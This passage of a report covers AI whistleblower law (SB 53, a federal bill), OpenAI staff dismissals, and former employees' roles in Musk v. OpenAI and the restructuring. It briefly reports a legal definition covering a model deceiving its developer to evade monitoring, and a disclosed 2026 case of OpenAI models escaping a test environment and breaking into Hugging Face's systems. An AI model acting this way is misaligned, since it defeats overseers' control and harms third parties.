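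Technology companies fought the bill mainly over its safety requirements, the cost of compliance and the possible effect on freely shared models. They said little about its whistleblower section. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill that month, including the whistleblower protections. In his veto message, quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Newsom argued that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

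### The narrower law California passed

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Wiener said he based it on the recommendations of an expert panel Newsom commissioned after the veto, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The panel's influence on the law is therefore much clearer than the letter's.

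The panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors and board members too, but amendments in early September limited the main protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies worried about trade secrets and about people using the protections unfairly. Achiam had raised much the same worries.

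A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the SB 53 rules. The danger test is a version of the "substantial and specific danger" standard that protects federal workers. General unease about AI or a minor fault would not meet it, but an employee does not have to prove that a law was broken or that harm will happen.

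California added a high threshold by requiring that the danger result from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

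The San Francisco Public Press seems to read the law too strictly when it says that most reports qualify only after someone has been hurt. The test for what an employee may report concerns foreseeable risk. Actual injury is required by the definition of some "critical safety incidents", which helps decide whose job the law covers. Even that definition does not always require injury. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* also counts as an incident a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

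Under SB 53, the tester in the example could take her evidence to the attorney general before the launch. A colleague in product design who noticed the same danger probably could not rely on the new protection. But because SB 53 gives developers legal duties, that colleague could report a breach of those duties under the older section 1102.5. Lessig had wanted regulation to have this effect. SB 53 would not give either employee a right to tell a journalist.

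The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The signatories had asked for a similar channel that would also have reached an independent organisation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points to another gap, the lack of protection for outside evaluators, whom companies may hire to test their models.

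### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect AI workers across the country who report a substantial and specific danger or a violation of law. A danger that might kill ten people would fall below California's threshold but could meet the bill's.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department did not act. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. Employers could not make staff waive these rights by contract.

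In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office justified the bill by pointing to restrictive severance agreements and NDAs. LawAI likewise traces the bill to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers, which it says helped convince employees, commentators and lawmakers that the law had gaps. The letter is part of that history, but there is no good evidence that it caused the bill.

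The bill has not advanced on its own, but supporters could attach its text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. GovInfo records show that Grassley and Senator Dick Durbin submitted two amendments, numbered 6016 and 6017, to the defence bill for the 2027 financial year. One of them may contain the whistleblower text. The Senate ordered both to lie on the table, so senators had not adopted them but could take them up later. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the federal proposals, and as of December there was no public sign that any of these proposals had become law.

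### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni around 1 October 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, which they deny.

If OpenAI is right, SB 53 probably would not protect the disclosure, because its list of recipients does not include outside safety groups. The 2024 letter's signatories wanted staff to be able to take risk-related concerns to an independent expert body, so the law still falls well short of their proposal on this point. It is not publicly known whether the alleged disclosure concerned a serious risk.

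If the researchers are correct, they may not need a broader right to disclose. They would need to show that OpenAI punished them for something the law protects, such as an internal warning about a catastrophic risk, and motive is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

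## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI

In April 2025 Lessig represented twelve former OpenAI employees who wanted to tell the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company why nonprofit control mattered. Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from the nonprofit he had helped to found.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned restructuring

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it between $38 million and $45 million, depending on the account. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He claimed they had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit working for humanity and had then turned it into a business that enriched insiders. He also sued Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI.

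In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that was controlled by the nonprofit and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep shares and run charitable projects, but it would no longer control the business.

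A central question was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for the purpose he was promised (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland hearing the case, called that question a "toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring before trial. But she thought the public interest probably justified an early trial on it, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She had yet to rule on requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss many of Musk's other claims.

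### What Lessig filed

On 11 April Lessig asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief and attached the proposed text. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) names his clients. At least four had signed the "right to warn" letter: Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. The other eight were Todor Markov, Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger, Neil Chowdhury, Rosemary Campbell and Steven Adler. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy at various times between 2018 and 2024.

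Eugene Volokh, a law professor known for his work on free speech, was Lessig's local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who assists one from elsewhere. He confirmed this in *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026), a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, and added that he hadn't followed the case closely enough to comment on it. His role is therefore little evidence of what he thought of the argument.

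The former employees opposed dismissal of the lawsuit (MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025), which put them on Musk's side of that question. Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that what mattered was the nonprofit keeping control. This distinction is reasonable. Musk had commercial reasons for suing, since he owned a competing AI company, xAI, and had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI that February, but a person could distrust those reasons and still want a court to hear the claim.

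### The argument for nonprofit control

The former employees relied heavily on the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles the company published in 2018. In it, OpenAI committed to making sure that AGI benefits everyone, putting safety research first, and avoiding uses of AGI that concentrate power. OpenAI also made the unusual promise that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

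They said nonprofit control made these promises believable, and that OpenAI had used it to attract staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reported that the former employees also recalled a staff meeting in late 2020 at which Altman spoke about the importance of nonprofit control. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors."

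The December 2024 plan would have moved control to the PBC and left the nonprofit as a shareholder. The nonprofit could then have lost the power to keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing. Suppose a careful competitor is a year from AGI and OpenAI is two years away. A board that answers only to a charity could order the company to stop and help, even if this made its shares worthless. The former employees thought a company controlled by its shareholders would have every incentive to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". They concluded that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" by agreeing to give up control, as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. Lessig added that this would betray employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments.

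The point about incentives is persuasive, but it assumes that the nonprofit would use its power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. Its legal control was weaker in practice than on paper, though without that control the board could not have tried to remove him.

The argument also did not fit Musk's case well. He had to show what OpenAI's founders promised him, and he relied on emails from 2015 to 2019. Altman's statements to staff in 2020 and to senators in 2023 could show that OpenAI presented nonprofit control as essential, but not that it had made a binding promise to Musk.

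### Todor Markov's declaration

Lessig attached a three-page declaration by Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Markov described the exit agreements and Altman's denial that he had known about them. He wrote that the episode convinced him Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". He inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important matters too, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, which Markov now saw as "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

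The company documents Altman signed support Markov's complaint about the exit agreements. The claim about the charter is much more speculative, because someone can mislead staff about a contract and still believe in the company's mission.

Markov worked for a competitor, which is some reason for caution. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

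OpenAI didn't respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the for-profit arm would have the same structure as Anthropic ("where some of these former employees now work") and xAI. This didn't address the main objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control. The comparison with Anthropic didn't help much either, since some of OpenAI's recruits had turned Anthropic down because they preferred OpenAI's structure.

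### Why the judge refused the brief

On 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, refused leave to file the brief. She explained in two sentences of a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she had to resolve. She did not rule on whether the former employees' account was true.

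Her reason follows from how a motion to dismiss works. Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explained that OpenAI and Microsoft argued Musk had no valid legal claims even if all the facts he alleged were true. At that stage a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy, so twelve people confirming that OpenAI had promised nonprofit control could not help her decide. If the case went to trial, they should give their evidence as witnesses, so that OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine them.

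A brief on the law might have done better, such as one arguing that emails and public statements can create a charitable trust under California law. In the same footnote, the judge declined OpenAI's request to consider documents from related state court litigation, which she also found unhelpful.

The former employees got much of the outcome they wanted, but not because of their brief. Gonzalez Rogers had already refused in March to dismiss the charitable trust claim, which was the closest to the brief's argument, so the brief could hardly have changed that result. In May she also let Musk pursue claims including fraud and breach of an implied contract, and dismissed others, such as false advertising and racketeering.

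Encode, an AI policy group that later co-sponsored California's SB 53, had been more successful a few months earlier. In its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), it asked to file a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction against the restructuring. OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief. A judge must consider the public interest before granting an injunction, and an outside group can help by explaining how the public might be harmed. A motion to dismiss rarely involves the public interest.

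Gonzalez Rogers didn't compare the two briefs, so the difference in timing is only a likely explanation. If it is right, Lessig's clients might have been heard if they had filed before she ruled on the injunction. That might not have achieved much, since she denied the injunction despite Encode's brief.

### The letter to the attorneys general

On 23 April, while his request was still before the judge, Lessig and more than 30 others also published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Five of his twelve clients signed it: Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, listed four more former employees among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 letter.

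The signatories argued that OpenAI's nonprofit owed a legal duty to its beneficiaries, the public, and that giving up control over AGI would breach that duty. They argued that the change would also deprive the attorneys general of much of their power to protect the public's interest in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes an early email proposing that the technology belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, demand more information from OpenAI and make sure the nonprofit kept control.

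A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had already asked the state's attorney general to halt the plan. Its main worry was whether the nonprofit would get a fair price for the assets it gave up. Lessig and his co-signatories objected to the nonprofit's loss of control, so even a very high price wouldn't have satisfied them.

The attorneys general were a better audience for the former employees than the judge was. California's attorney general makes sure that charities use their assets for their charitable purposes, so facts about how OpenAI had described its mission were relevant. Unlike Musk, the attorneys general didn't have to prove that OpenAI had promised them anything. OpenAI also needed their approval to restructure, and it had to finish by the end of the year to receive the full $40 billion from an investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

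OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would be "strengthened" and again pointed out that some former employees worked at Anthropic. The letter's organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked there.

### OpenAI's reversal and the October 2025 restructuring

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, though the for-profit arm would still become a PBC. Musk's lawyers dismissed this as a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*.

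The announcement came less than four weeks after Lessig's filing, but there is no good evidence that the brief caused it. OpenAI said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The attorneys general could withhold their approval, whereas the brief had no legal force once the judge rejected it. News coverage of the brief may have added to the pressure on OpenAI. The open letter is somewhat more likely to have had an influence because it went to the attorneys general, but they were already involved by then. Delaware's attorney general had filed her own brief in Musk's case months before.

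OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. In return for letting the change go ahead, the two attorneys general secured 20 concessions, according to a review by the letter's organisers, Not For Private Gain (2026). Several of them dealt with the former employees' concerns:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
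- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.
- The PBC must adopt the OpenAI Charter, including the promise to stop competing and assist.

The organisers still called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". The cap on profits is gone, and almost the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors largely supervise themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two directors would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026 it had one, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The organisers also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone specifically to help oversee the PBC. They had campaigned against the original plan and are not neutral, but their complaints are specific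 and OpenAI could answer them by publishing more.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that nobody had pushed back. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The organisers cite evidence that OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

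### The trial and the verdict

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's main remaining claims to trial. Musk dropped the fraud claims before the trial began, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The unjust enrichment claim was that OpenAI and its leaders had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury would be advisory and the judge would make the final decision.

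At least one of the twelve testified. Musk's lawyers called Campbell, who goes by Rosie, on 7 May. She had worked on a team that studied how to prepare for AGI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. She told the jury that the company dissolved her team in 2024, and that it would be hard to achieve the mission without such work. She was also concerned that the directors who joined the board after Altman's return had less safety experience.

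In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers tested whether OpenAI could afford its mission without commercial deals. Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed large amounts of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The judge had turned away this kind of factual evidence a year earlier, but it was admissible now because the facts were in dispute and OpenAI could challenge the witness.

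On 18 May, the nine jurors found unanimously, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. Because Musk sued in 2024, the finding concerned what had happened years earlier, not the December 2024 plan that the former employees opposed. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

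Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He may struggle there because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said the evidence for the jury's finding was so substantial that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). As of December 2026, no ruling on an appeal was publicly known.
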